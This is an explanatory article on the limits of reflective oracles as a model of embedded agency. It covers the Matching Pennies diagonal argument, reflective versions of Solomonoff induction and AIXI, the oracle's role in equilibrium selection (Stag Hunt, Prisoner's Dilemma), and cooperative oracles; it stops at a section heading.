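# Limits of reflective oracles as a model of embedded agency

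## To 2015: an agent inside its world, and what a reflective oracle does for it

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that a computer program can query about how other programs will behave, including programs that use the same device and the program asking. Researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of artificial intelligence, developed the idea between 2013 and 2015. No ordinary computer can run a reflective oracle, but theorists can use it to write down a consistent mathematical model of an agent that reasons about a world containing itself and other equally capable agents.

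An embedded agent is a part of the world it reasons about and acts on, made of the same stuff and smaller than the whole. People and robots are embedded agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts them with a man playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Much of the theory of rational choice describes someone in his position.

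That theory starts from a perfect Bayesian reasoner, an agent that spreads probability over possible worlds and revises it as evidence comes in. It assumes that the agent can work out exactly what every action would lead to in each possible world, even if it is unsure which one it lives in. Nobody thinks real agents can do this, but *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) raises a worse problem, which is that the assumption fails even with unlimited computing power once the world contains other agents of the same kind.

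### Two programs that know each other's code

Their example is Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the first player wins a dollar; if they differ, the second player wins. Now let both players be deterministic programs with unlimited time and memory, and let each have the other's source code. (A standard result in computability theory, Kleene's second recursion theorem, guarantees that two programs can contain each other's code in this way.)

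Each program plays either heads or tails with certainty. Suppose the first plays heads. The second can predict this, so it plays tails. But the first can predict that too, so it plays tails, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that the first plays tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. So if both programs predict correctly and play to win, no pair of moves is consistent.

If two programs each try to predict the other in the obvious way, by running it, the first starts running the second, which starts running the first, and so on without end, so neither ever makes a move. The economist Ken Binmore described this difficulty in 1987, writing in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but can't do that and also take part in the game.

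A halting oracle is a hypothetical black box that answers whether any given ordinary program will ever stop. A player with one could predict an ordinary program without getting stuck in a loop, but not an opponent that also has one, because the oracle answers questions only about machines without a halting oracle. A second, stronger oracle could deal with machines that use the first, but not with machines that use the second, and so on. Demski and Garrabrant describe the resulting hierarchy, in which each type of machine has answers about the types below it but none about its own. Giving two equal players stronger oracles therefore doesn't help them predict each other.

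We cannot simply assume an oracle that answers questions about the machines that use it. Benya Fallenstein (2014) gives the short argument in *Topological truth predicates*, the forum post that first set out the MIRI approach in public. If a machine could learn from its oracle whether it was about to output heads or tails, someone could build a machine that asks and then outputs the opposite. This argument, which logicians call diagonalization, rules out every deterministic oracle of this kind.

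Game theory avoids this problem by letting players randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads with probability 1/2. Against such an opponent, heads and tails have the same expected payoff, so neither player can gain by deviating or by trying to outguess the other.

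This works, but to state a problem in game theory you must first list the players and then give them special rules, while the rest of the world follows ordinary ones. In reality, as Fallenstein and colleagues put it, players are no more special than rocks or clouds. They wanted to get the game-theoretic answer without having to list the players first.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction, the best-known ideal of learning, has the same difficulty. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in 1964 as a method for predicting a sequence of bits. Every computer program serves as a hypothesis, and a program n bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. After each new bit, the method discards every program whose output disagrees with the sequence so far. The forecast probability that the next bit will be 1 is the share of the remaining weight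 held by programs that print 1 next. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the data come from a computable probability distribution, these forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

But some programs stop printing and run forever, and no program can reliably distinguish them from slow ones. Solomonoff induction is therefore uncomputable, although it considers only programs as hypotheses. If the source of the bits contains a Solomonoff inductor, that source is uncomputable too. The guarantee of accuracy then no longer holds, as Jessica Taylor explained in *Forum Digest* under her forum name, jessicata (2015).

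Restricting the inductor to a smaller set of programs still leaves it outside its own hypotheses. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) considers a version limited to programs below a certain length that take at most t steps between one bit and the next. This version is computable, but running all those programs takes it more than t steps per bit. Any world that contains it must also take more than t steps per bit, which puts that world outside its hypotheses, so Soares concludes that it "would assign zero probability to its own existence".

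Giving a predictor a stronger deterministic oracle also fails, for much the same reason that halting oracles fail in Matching Pennies. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, states that no deterministic oracle is enough to compute the forecasts of a predictor that does nearly as well as any of the Solomonoff-style hypotheses the oracle makes available. Moving to the next stronger oracle adds more hypotheses, and that oracle is again not enough to compute the best predictor for the larger set.

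AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, turns Solomonoff's predictor into an agent. On each turn it sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. To choose an action, it considers every sequence of actions up to some time horizon. For each sequence, it averages the total reward over all programs that fit the history so far, again giving shorter programs more weight. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average. Because AIXI relies on Solomonoff's uncomputable mixture, it is not among the programs it considers as possible environments. It therefore has no accurate hypothesis about a game in which its opponent is another AIXI.

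AIXI also stands outside its environment more literally. Soares pictures a wall between the two, with one slit for observations and another for actions. He then describes a box of ten prizes. The agent can take one prize or crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking it requires a very heavy computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The heat from the agent's thinking therefore affects the world without passing through either slit. An embedded agent has to account for such effects, but Hutter's framework cannot represent them.

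### The two conditions

A reflective oracle escapes the diagonal argument by giving up a very small amount of determinism. It answers questions about probabilistic oracle machines, which are programs that can flip coins and query an oracle. Each question is roughly whether a machine M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, where p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The oracle's reply, O(M, p), is either 0 or 1.

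Take first the machines that are certain to halt and to output 0 or 1. An oracle O is reflective if it meets two conditions for every such machine M, when M runs with O itself, and for every p:

- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 for certain;
- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 for certain.

When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer, or pick one at random with any odds. Each call uses fresh randomness, even when a program repeats the same question.

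These conditions constrain an oracle without saying how to compute one. They are also circular, since the behaviour of M depends on O and the conditions on O depend on the behaviour of M. Do they clash, as they did for deterministic oracles? The natural test is the machine that caused the trouble before. Let

M() = 1 − O(M, 0.5).

This machine, M, queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the reply. If the oracle replies 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

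If x is less than 1/2, M outputs 1 more than half the time, so the first condition forces the reply to be 1. That makes x equal to 1, a contradiction. If x is greater than 1/2, M outputs 1 less than half the time, so the second condition forces the reply to be 0. That makes x equal to 0, also a contradiction. So x must be 1/2. When the oracle replies by tossing a fair coin, M outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither condition applies and the coin toss is allowed.

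In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) add that every reflective oracle must treat this machine this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for multi-agent learning, uses the same "liar" machine to introduce the idea. The probabilities need not be one half. If a liar asks about the threshold 0.7, the oracle must reply 1 with probability 0.3, and the liar then outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

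That works for one machine, but an oracle has to satisfy the conditions for all machines at once. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. This version is closely related to the results economists use to show that Nash equilibria exist.

Machines that may run forever need a slightly more general rule. The oracle must reply 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Consider a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must reply 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.5. Kusum's version of the definition also requires a single cut-off between 0.3 and 0.5 at which the reply switches. In effect, the oracle divides the remaining 0.2 probability between the two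 outputs, as though the machine always gave an answer.

A reflective oracle indicates what a machine outputs if it outputs anything, but doesn't indicate whether it does. Leike and colleagues proved that no single program can use every reflective oracle to decide which programs halt. At least one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can approximate it with guesses that eventually settle.

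### How an agent chooses

Fallenstein and colleagues then build an agent that uses the oracle to decide. They describe the world by a program, which may call the oracle, and make the agent one of its subroutines. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a second program that gives the outcome if its action were replaced by either one, with everything else left as it is. This makes it a causal decision theory agent, which judges an action by its effects. The two outcomes have utilities u(0) and u(1), scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

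The agent can't find the better action by simulating the world again and again, because the world may contain other agents doing the same thing, and the simulations could loop. So it delegates the comparison. Let E be a machine that works out both outcomes once and then outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

If the two actions are equally good, this is 1/2. If action 1 is better on average it is more than 1/2, and if action 0 is better it is less. The agent is then a single call to the oracle:

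A = O(E, 1/2).

Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, and let utility be dollars divided by 20. Then u(0) = 1 and u(1) = 0.75, and E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. That is below 1/2, so the oracle must reply 0, and the agent takes the $20. When the actions tie, the oracle may reply at random, but both actions are then optimal. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agent maximises expected utility exactly when the oracle satisfies the two conditions for the question (E, 1/2). An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on.

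The construction also prevents the infinite loop. In a world with two such agents, the first agent's machine E₁ has to run the second agent, but the second agent's program is a single oracle call, which returns at once. Each agent's code can therefore refer to the other's without causing an endless simulation.

With a reflective oracle, both players in Matching Pennies choose heads with probability 1/2. Let action 1 be heads, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the first and second player choose heads. The first player wins by matching, so heads gives it s₂ on average and tails gives it 1 − s₂. By the formula, E₁ then outputs 1 with probability s₂. The second player wins by differing, so E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − s₁. If s₂ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to make the first player choose heads for certain. Then E₂ would output 1 with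 probability 0, and the second player would have to choose tails for certain, contradicting the assumption about s₂. An s₂ below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so s₂ is 1/2, and a similar argument shows that s₁ is 1/2. The liar machine leads to the same kind of contradiction, but with one program instead of two.

The general theorem covers games with any number of players and two actions each. When agents of this kind play such a game, their action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies the two conditions for the questions those agents ask. A reflective oracle satisfies them for all questions, so agents that use one always play a Nash equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play. The randomness in their mixed strategies comes from the oracle's replies at the threshold. The agents don't need to be told that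 their opponents are players, because the opponents are part of the world program.

The theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium will be a good one. A commenter on the 2014 post asked about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Fallenstein replied that these agents defect, and added that this was not meant as a recommendation.

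The construction keeps one part of the older picture. The agent is given a function from its action to the outcome, and the function takes in nothing else about the agent. The agent's opponents are now ordinary parts of the world, but the agent itself still affects the world through something like Soares's second slit.

### Reflective versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Agents that choose only once are a limited model of intelligence. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (April 2015) announced a companion paper, *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015), which applied reflective oracles to learning. Its hypotheses are probabilistic oracle machines instead of ordinary programs, and each machine takes the bits so far and returns the next one.

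Some hypotheses are machines that might never stop, so each machine is first replaced with a substitute that does. The substitute tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the oracle whether the original machine returns 1 with probability above 0.5, and returns the reply. On tails, it asks the same question, uses the reply to move the threshold to 0.25 or 0.75, and starts again from the coin toss. This is a binary search, stopped at a random moment, for the threshold at which the oracle's replies switch. The substitute returns 1 with probability equal to that threshold, and every output is at least as likely as it was under the original machine.

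The reflective inductor picks one of these substitutes at random, favouring short ones. It computes the probability that the substitute assigns to the bits observed so far and keeps the substitute with that probability; otherwise it draws another. It then returns the next bit of the machine it kept. A probabilistic oracle machine can do all of this, so the inductor is one of its own hypotheses. An environment could always output whichever bit the inductor gives the lower probability. This strategy would defeat any deterministic predictor the environment could consult, but the reflective inductor learns to give each bit probability 1/2, which is correct in this environment.

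Reflective AIXI takes the same approach. It is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are machines with a reflective oracle, so its hypotheses can include environments that contain other reflective AIXIs. If it learns that it is in such an environment, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium against them.

### What the model takes for granted, and what it was for

A learner of this sort needs realizability, the assumption that the true environment has positive probability in the agent's prior, the distribution it starts from. The version for games is called a grain of truth, which means that each player gives some probability to the others' actual strategies. A grain of truth is much harder to achieve. Demski and Garrabrant remark that realizability may be unrealistic but is usually at least consistent, whereas in a game the assumption can be inconsistent, because each player's best strategy depends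 on what the others believe and must also be among the strategies they consider.

The model also relies on logical omniscience, which means that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs, including the result of every computation they determine. An agent that is certain of its world's laws and starting state is therefore certain of everything that follows, except what the laws leave to chance. Games with more than one Nash equilibrium also raise the problem of equilibrium selection, which is to explain which equilibrium the players will reach and why. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe the reflective oracle as a device that selects a "commonly-known fixed point" of the players' beliefs about one another.

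Fallenstein's 2014 post gives a general justification for such assumptions. An idealised model lets researchers set aside complications that don't matter to the problem at hand, and shows which complications come from which aspects of reality. Fallenstein and colleagues apply this reasoning to embedded agents. Unlike the textbook reasoner, real agents have limited computing power and no clean boundary separating them from the world. They suggest that a model that removes the limit on computing power but keeps the agent in the world "might" help show which features of realistic systems come from limited computation and which come from being inside the world. Taylor's digest likewise calls reflective oracles a useful model, but not a complete solution to the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner.

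Objections to the model should be judged against that purpose. That no one can build a reflective oracle is a weak objection, and its inventors said so themselves. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer who complains that a theorist's model would never run. The theorist answers that it was never supposed to, and that the aim was to understand something that also matters in models that do run. They side with the theorist, but add that the feature that makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it models. Reflective oracles would have this problem if, by lifting the limits on computation, they also removed or settled by fiat some difficulty that comes from being inside the world. The model would then still mix the two effects it was meant to separate.

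## From 2014: the oracle settles which equilibrium is played

The oldest objection to reflective oracles appeared in the comments on the post that introduced them. In November 2014 a reader asked Fallenstein what happens in games with several Nash equilibria, and whether bargaining problems would just pass to the oracle. The reader's example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a way to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Fallenstein agreed that the choice of equilibrium "gets outsourced to the oracle", but added that an oracle is not a method for choosing equilibria, because two methods that lead to the same equilibrium correspond to the same replies. The replies contain only the result of each game.

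The complaint that the agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an objection to their decision rule, not to the oracle. That game has only one equilibrium, so they defect whichever reflective oracle they use. In a game with several equilibria, the decision rule alone doesn't determine which one they play.

### An oracle for every equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues show that their agents always play a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game with two actions per player and rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

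The proof uses a stronger version of their existence theorem. For any set of questions and any fixed replies to them, there is an oracle that gives those replies and meets the two conditions on all the remaining questions. Suppose that in some equilibrium each player i chooses action 1 with probability sᵢ. Player i acts by asking the question (Eᵢ, 1/2), so the proof fixes the reply to that question to be 1 with probability sᵢ and uses the theorem to obtain the other replies. Replies fixed in advance could in general break the two conditions, but these don't, because for the agents' own questions the conditions only require that the strategies form an equilibrium.

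Fallenstein and colleagues present this as a merit because the model covers every equilibrium the classical theory allows in such games. The definition of a reflective oracle therefore rules out none of them. Someone who knew both agents' source code, the payoffs and all the laws of their world still couldn't say what the agents would do without knowing which oracle they had.

### A machine that confirms itself, and two hunters

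The indeterminacy doesn't depend on there being any players. Take the liar machine and remove the negation:

M() = O(M, 0.5).

This machine, M, queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the reply. If the oracle replies 1 with probability x, M also outputs 1 with probability x. If x is above 1/2, the first condition forces the reply to be 1, so x is 1, which is consistent. If x is below 1/2, the reply must be 0, so x is 0, which is also consistent. If x is exactly 1/2, the oracle may reply 1 with any probability, including 1/2. So M outputs 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the oracle. By the stronger existence theorem, each of these values occurs under some complete reflective oracle.

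The liar machine has one consistent answer and M has three, although the two programs differ by a single subtraction. The oracle's reply about M is correct in all three cases because the reply causes M to behave in a way that matches it.

Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to choose an oracle's replies by solving a game. Their method applies to any finite set of questions about machines that query the oracle only on questions in the same set, with a limit on how many calls each machine can make. It converts the set into a game whose Nash equilibria supply valid replies. For the machine above, the game has three players. The main player chooses 1 with probability x. A second player copies that probability, and a third plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the copier, with payoffs that force the copy to be exact in equilibrium. The main player earns 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing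 1, it earns 1 if the copier also chooses 1 and nothing otherwise. Choosing 1 is better when x is above 1/2 and worse when x is below it, which gives the same three solutions.

With real players, the choice of oracle affects how well they do. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters each go after a stag or a hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 1. A hunter who goes after the stag alone earns 0, and hare always pays 0.5. Let action 1 be stag, and let s be the probability that the other hunter chooses stag. Hunting stag is then worth s on average and hunting hare is worth 0.5, so the machine E, which compares the two actions, outputs 1 with probability

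(s − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = (s + 0.5) / 2.

This is above 1/2 exactly when s is above 1/2. If one hunter is more likely than not to hunt stag, the oracle must send the other after the stag for certain, which in turn commits the first. If one is less likely than not to hunt stag, both end up with hare. Three cases remain:

| Each hunter's chance of hunting stag | E outputs 1 with probability | Oracle's reply | Each hunter's average payoff |
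|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | always 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 or 1, at even odds | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | always 1 | 1 |

In every row, both hunters predict each other correctly and maximise expected utility, yet in two of the rows they earn 0.5 when they could earn 1. The oracle alone determines which payoff they get. Better reasoning would not help them, because neither can gain by changing only its own action.

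### Machines that never answer

An oracle also has some freedom over programs that may run forever, because the definition doesn't specify how to divide the probability of never halting between the possible outputs. For example, an oracle may treat a program that loops forever without calling the oracle as a coin with any bias. Wyeth and colleagues point out that different programs can have the same incomplete distribution, and that the oracle can complete each of them differently. Leike and colleagues' 2016 definition was looser still, since it let the oracle answer at random across the whole range that the missing probability leaves open, with no single cut-off.

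This affects learning agents because the reflective version of Solomonoff induction gives weight to every machine, including those that sometimes produce no output. Its forecasts therefore depend partly on how the oracle fills in the missing outputs. Wyeth and colleagues show that if an ordinary program can calculate a probability distribution to any desired precision, some machine produces that distribution whichever reflective oracle it uses. So the ordinary computable hypotheses are always available, but the other hypotheses can change with the oracle, as can the total weight each distribution receives.

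Wyeth and colleagues rely on the oracle's influence to answer an impossibility result by the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young. Suppose that nature adds a small random real number to each payoff in Matching Pennies. A rational player randomises only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected value, and the chance of an exact tie is then zero. The players therefore don't randomise, so they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply first that their setting has only countably many games, which excludes disturbances by arbitrary real numbers. They also reply that the oracle, through its treatment of machines that don't halt, influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two actions exactly equal in value. So in the learning version of the model, the oracle affects the beliefs that the players start with as well as the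 equilibrium they play.

### One oracle for everyone

All of this requires the agents to use the same oracle, because the two conditions cover only machines that run with O. Suppose the first hunter has an oracle under which everyone hunts stag, and the second has one under which everyone hunts hare. Each oracle is reflective for the machines that run with it, but both hunters predict the other wrongly, and the first hunts stag alone and earns nothing.

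Halting oracles don't raise this problem. Whether an ordinary program halts is a fact, so any two correct halting oracles agree, and two agents could acquire theirs separately. But two correct reflective oracles can disagree about what the hunters do, so sharing one is more like sharing a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. Unlike an ordinary convention, it covers every program anyone could write and is complete before anyone has acted.

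Wyeth and colleagues consider giving each agent its own oracle in games where the players have different sets of actions. These oracles would have to answer questions about one another consistently, so Wyeth and colleagues instead use a single oracle that tracks which symbols belong to which player. Separate oracles that met this consistency requirement would be equivalent to a single oracle anyway.

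Even with a shared oracle, the hunters can fail to coordinate, because each call uses fresh randomness. They have the same probability of getting each reply, but they can get different replies. In the middle row of the table, they make different choices half the time.

Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a common oracle "critical" and say it is hard to justify for people. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The comparison with culture seems weak, because people learn conventions by watching one another, whereas the oracle must already exist before agents can predict one another. Their case is stronger for a single agent that predicts its own behaviour, since it can sensibly use one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings.

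### Changing the agents

One way to narrow the choice is to use a refinement from game theory, which is a stricter test that some equilibria fail. At a one-day workshop at Stanford in May 2015, Jessica Taylor and five others tried this with trembling-hand equilibrium. In this refinement, every player has a small chance of acting at random, and only the equilibria that survive as this chance shrinks to zero count. The test is easy to adapt to oracles by adding a little noise to every oracle call, finding reflective oracles for the noisy programs, and taking the limit as the noise disappears.

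The test removes equilibria that depend on nobody ever making a mistake, but it removes none of the Stag Hunt's equilibria. If both hunters hunt hare and each has a 1 per cent chance of choosing stag by mistake, hare is still a much better choice. The equilibrium where both hunt stag survives for the same reason. The mixed equilibrium survives too, because it already gives every action a positive probability.

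The workshop also tried equilibria based on evidential reasoning, in which a player treats its own action as evidence about what the others do. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma then becomes an equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium also qualifies, so the oracle selects from a larger set than before. The definition turned out to be too loose, and Taylor conceded in the discussion afterwards that it was probably wrong.

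Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, changed the agents' decision rule instead. He was aiming for superrationality, the idea that players who reason alike should be able to reach the outcome that is best for them jointly. His agent asks the oracle for the odds that it and its opponent will choose each action, then checks whether some small shift in both players' odds would benefit both. If so, it shifts its own odds slightly in that direction. Otherwise it acts with the odds the oracle gave. The oracle's prediction is wrong if the agent departs from it, so the only consistent predictions are those that no small shift would improve for both players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rules out mutual defection.

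The simplest version of this agent cooperates even with an opponent that always defects, so Armstrong added a rule that it defects when it would otherwise do worse than it could guarantee for itself. In the Stag Hunt, the agent can still get stuck hunting hare. With the payoffs above, if both hunters choose stag with probability s, each earns 0.5 + s(s − 0.5) on average. This is less than 0.5 for every s between 0 and 1/2, so small initial steps towards stag make both hunters worse off. Armstrong considered an agent that would keep moving towards stag despite such losses. In his version of the game, where a hare is worth 3, that agent could end up with 3/4 against an opponent that always hunts hare.

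Taylor proposed a simpler program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, called NicerBot. With a small probability ε it cooperates outright. Otherwise it asks the oracle about its opponent and cooperates with the same probability as the opponent does. When two NicerBots meet, each one's probability of cooperating, x, satisfies

x = ε + (1 − ε)x,

and the only solution is x = 1. If ε were zero, the equation would read x = x and every level of cooperation would be consistent. A tiny amount of unconditional cooperation thus takes the decision away from the oracle altogether. The price is that an opponent that always defects can exploit NicerBot with probability ε.

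### Cooperative oracles

The most developed repair began as an attempt to avoid that drawback. According to a comment under the second post of *Cooperative Oracles*, the project started as a search for an agent that cooperates with itself under every reflective oracle and that nobody can exploit, even by ε, but it ended up changing the oracle instead. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) presents the idea as joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. It attaches a utility function to every machine, then selects a reflective oracle that is roughly Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative would benefit some machines without harming others. The programs still do exactly what their code specifies, and the oracle still gives correct replies, because optimality only decides between consistent sets of replies.

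If two players each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other does, every level of cooperation is consistent, and a cooperative oracle selects full cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, it selects the bottom row of the table. A cooperative oracle makes no difference to ordinary utility maximisers in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they have only one equilibrium.

The second post applies the idea to bargaining. Each player specifies a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, and the procedure picks a Pareto optimal point from those that everyone accepts. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a point exists, provided that each player always has some acceptable response to what the others do, and that its acceptable responses form a convex set without sudden gaps. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.)

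In one example, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also insists that for every unit its own payoff falls below 1.1, the other's must fall 0.1 below 0.8. Both demands are met exactly when each player's payoff u satisfies u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), which gives each about 0.77. Each gets less than 1 because they disagree about fairness, but they still reach a deal, and neither gains from its excessive demand.

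Ordinary Pareto optimality cannot help us choose between reflective oracles, because every reflective oracle is Pareto optimal. An oracle answers questions about all machines, and for every machine with some utility function there is another with the opposite one, so any change that helps the first harms the second. Similarly, every outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma is Pareto optimal if we also count the preferences of a jailer who wants the prisoners to serve longer sentences.

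The third post of *Cooperative Oracles* therefore introduces stratified Pareto optimality, which ignores spectators. One player depends on another if its program asks the oracle about the other, either directly or through a chain of such questions. A change counts as a stratified improvement for a player if three things hold:

- that player gains;
- everyone it depends on does at least as well as before;
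- nobody's utility changes except that of players who depend on it.

A move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a stratified improvement for either prisoner. The jailer's loss doesn't block it, because the prisoners' programs never make queries about the jailer. The jailer can't demand longer sentences, because the prisoners don't depend on him and so their utilities must stay the same.

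With finitely many players, a stratified optimum always exists. To construct one, we group together the players who depend on one another, start with a group that depends on nobody outside it, and choose a Pareto optimal point for that group. We then hold that group's behaviour fixed and move on to the next group.

This procedure can fail with infinitely many players. *Cooperative Oracles* gives the example of a line of players, one for each integer, who each want to output 1 as often as possible. If the player before it outputs 1 with probability zero, a player may choose any probability. Otherwise it must choose half of its predecessor's. Any consistent arrangement has a player with only zeros before it, and it can be improved by letting that player output 1 with certainty. But the same change could be made starting from an earlier player, so a further improvement is always possible. Garrabrant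 and his collaborators settled for almost stratified optima, which are limits of stratified ones, and proved that these exist for any collection of players.

In 2018 Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, extended those results from players' strategies to oracles. Appel's main theorem is that some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal for every player. That oracle is fully stratified Pareto optimal for players in any finite group whose chains of dependence end, which covers nearly all the games economists study. A second theorem is that, for any point that is consistent for the players' strategies, there is an oracle that makes them play it, provided each player's behaviour varies continuously with the others' probabilities. A utility maximiser in Matching Pennies doesn't meet this condition, because its best choice jumps from one side of the coin to the other when the opponent's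 probability of playing heads crosses 1/2.

Kakutani's theorem allows a player's response to be discontinuous if the player has a convex set of possible responses at the jump. The natural source of such a set is the oracle's freedom to reply at random at the threshold, but Appel found that this freedom doesn't always produce a convex set. Suppose player A tosses a fair coin and player B asks the question (A, 0.5). If the reply is 0, B makes move 3. If it is 1, B asks again, and makes move 1 if the second reply is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. When the oracle replies 1 with probability r, B makes moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities r², r(1 − r) and 1 − r.

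At r = 1/2 the three moves have probabilities of 25, 25 and 50 per cent, and at r = 1 they have 100, 0 and 0. Convexity would require some oracle to produce the average, which is 62.5, 12.5 and 25. No oracle does, because giving move 1 a probability of 62.5 per cent requires r to be about 0.79, and the other two moves then get 16.6 and 20.9 per cent. Appel concluded that the continuity requirement has to stay until someone finds a better account of where the set of responses comes from.

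The definition of dependence is also flawed because it counts even tiny effects. A commenter on the third post imagined a third player who must choose which of the two prisoners receives one ten-billionth of a unit of utility. Everyone then depends on everyone under the definition. If the third player's interests are opposed to the prisoners', every outcome is optimal again, although the prisoners have almost no reason to care about the third player. Garrabrant agreed and said the group had not worked out how to deal with this.

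Even without the flaw, the repair would be partial. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a film and the other a board game. Both ways of meeting are Pareto optimal, and the choice of cooperative oracle determines which one happens. A cooperative oracle also doesn't help with the self-confirming machine unless someone gives the machine a utility function. Finally, the agents must still share an oracle, and the theorems show that a good convention exists but not why the agents would have that one.

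Appel's *Distributed Cooperation* tried to answer this last point with a procedure that reaches a Pareto optimal equilibrium without an oracle to choose it. The procedure divides the possible strategies into small cells, which the players rule out in rounds, each starting with the cells it likes least, until one remains. Appel proved that the process can always continue while two or more cells are left. But it judges each cell by its midpoint, and a commenter pointed out that this can hide very large losses. The process might settle on payoffs of 2, 2 and 3 when 100, 100 and 3 was available, because the midpoint nearest to the better outcome gives the third player slightly less than 3. Appel agreed and adopted a weaker aim, an outcome where no alternative would make every player better off by more than a small margin.

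Few people seem to have worked on cooperative oracles since. Garrabrant stopped the series after three of five planned posts because a coauthor was writing a paper. When a reader asked about three years later whether the paper existed, Garrabrant replied that he did not intend to return to the subject and pointed to Appel's work. In July 2025, *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) described an agent that uses a reflective oracle to predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth wrote that one would probably want a cooperative oracle for games between the agent and its own copies, but that he had not studied this yet.

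### Whether game theory has the same gap

Defenders of the model can reply that it inherits this problem from classical game theory, which also allows three equilibria in the Stag Hunt. As Wyeth and colleagues observe, classical game theory simply assumes that the players will arrive at a Nash equilibrium, and it is not clear why they should learn to play any particular one. Reflective oracles at least make the assumption explicit. Their original purpose was to show that equal agents can reason about one another without contradiction, and for that it is enough that some equilibrium exists.

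The reply is weaker when the model serves as a theory of what an agent does. A game theorist can leave the choice of equilibrium to things outside the game, such as the players' history or their country's customs. But the world program of Fallenstein and colleagues is supposed to contain everything, including the players, so only the oracle is left to settle which equilibrium is played. The self-confirming machine has the same indeterminacy without any players.

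A single agent can face this equilibrium selection problem too. Suppose someone runs two copies of one program, with a shared goal, on the Stag Hunt. Anyone planning for both would choose stag, but if each copy queries the oracle about what the other will do, both may hunt hare.

Wyeth discusses a related single-agent case, suggested by Appel. The agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims well, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. Wyeth's agent plans one step at a time and predicts its later actions. If it assigns too much probability to jumping in and then sinking, it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum. With ordinary planning, the agent would jump in and swim. The agent's prior matters here as well as the oracle, but again a pessimistic belief prevents the experience that would correct it. Wyeth had hoped to prove that an agent with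 enough trust in its own future choices acts almost optimally. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't take, and suggests that cooperative oracles might repair it.

The choice of oracle can have a lasting influence, unlike the choice of programming language in Solomonoff induction. Both choices are arbitrary, but the choice of language, which determines which programs count as short, affects the forecasts less and less as data come in. If the oracle leads hunters to hunt hare, they see only hare-hunting, and however long they watch, everything they observe confirms that they were right to hunt hare.

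## From 2015: the agent knows what every program will do

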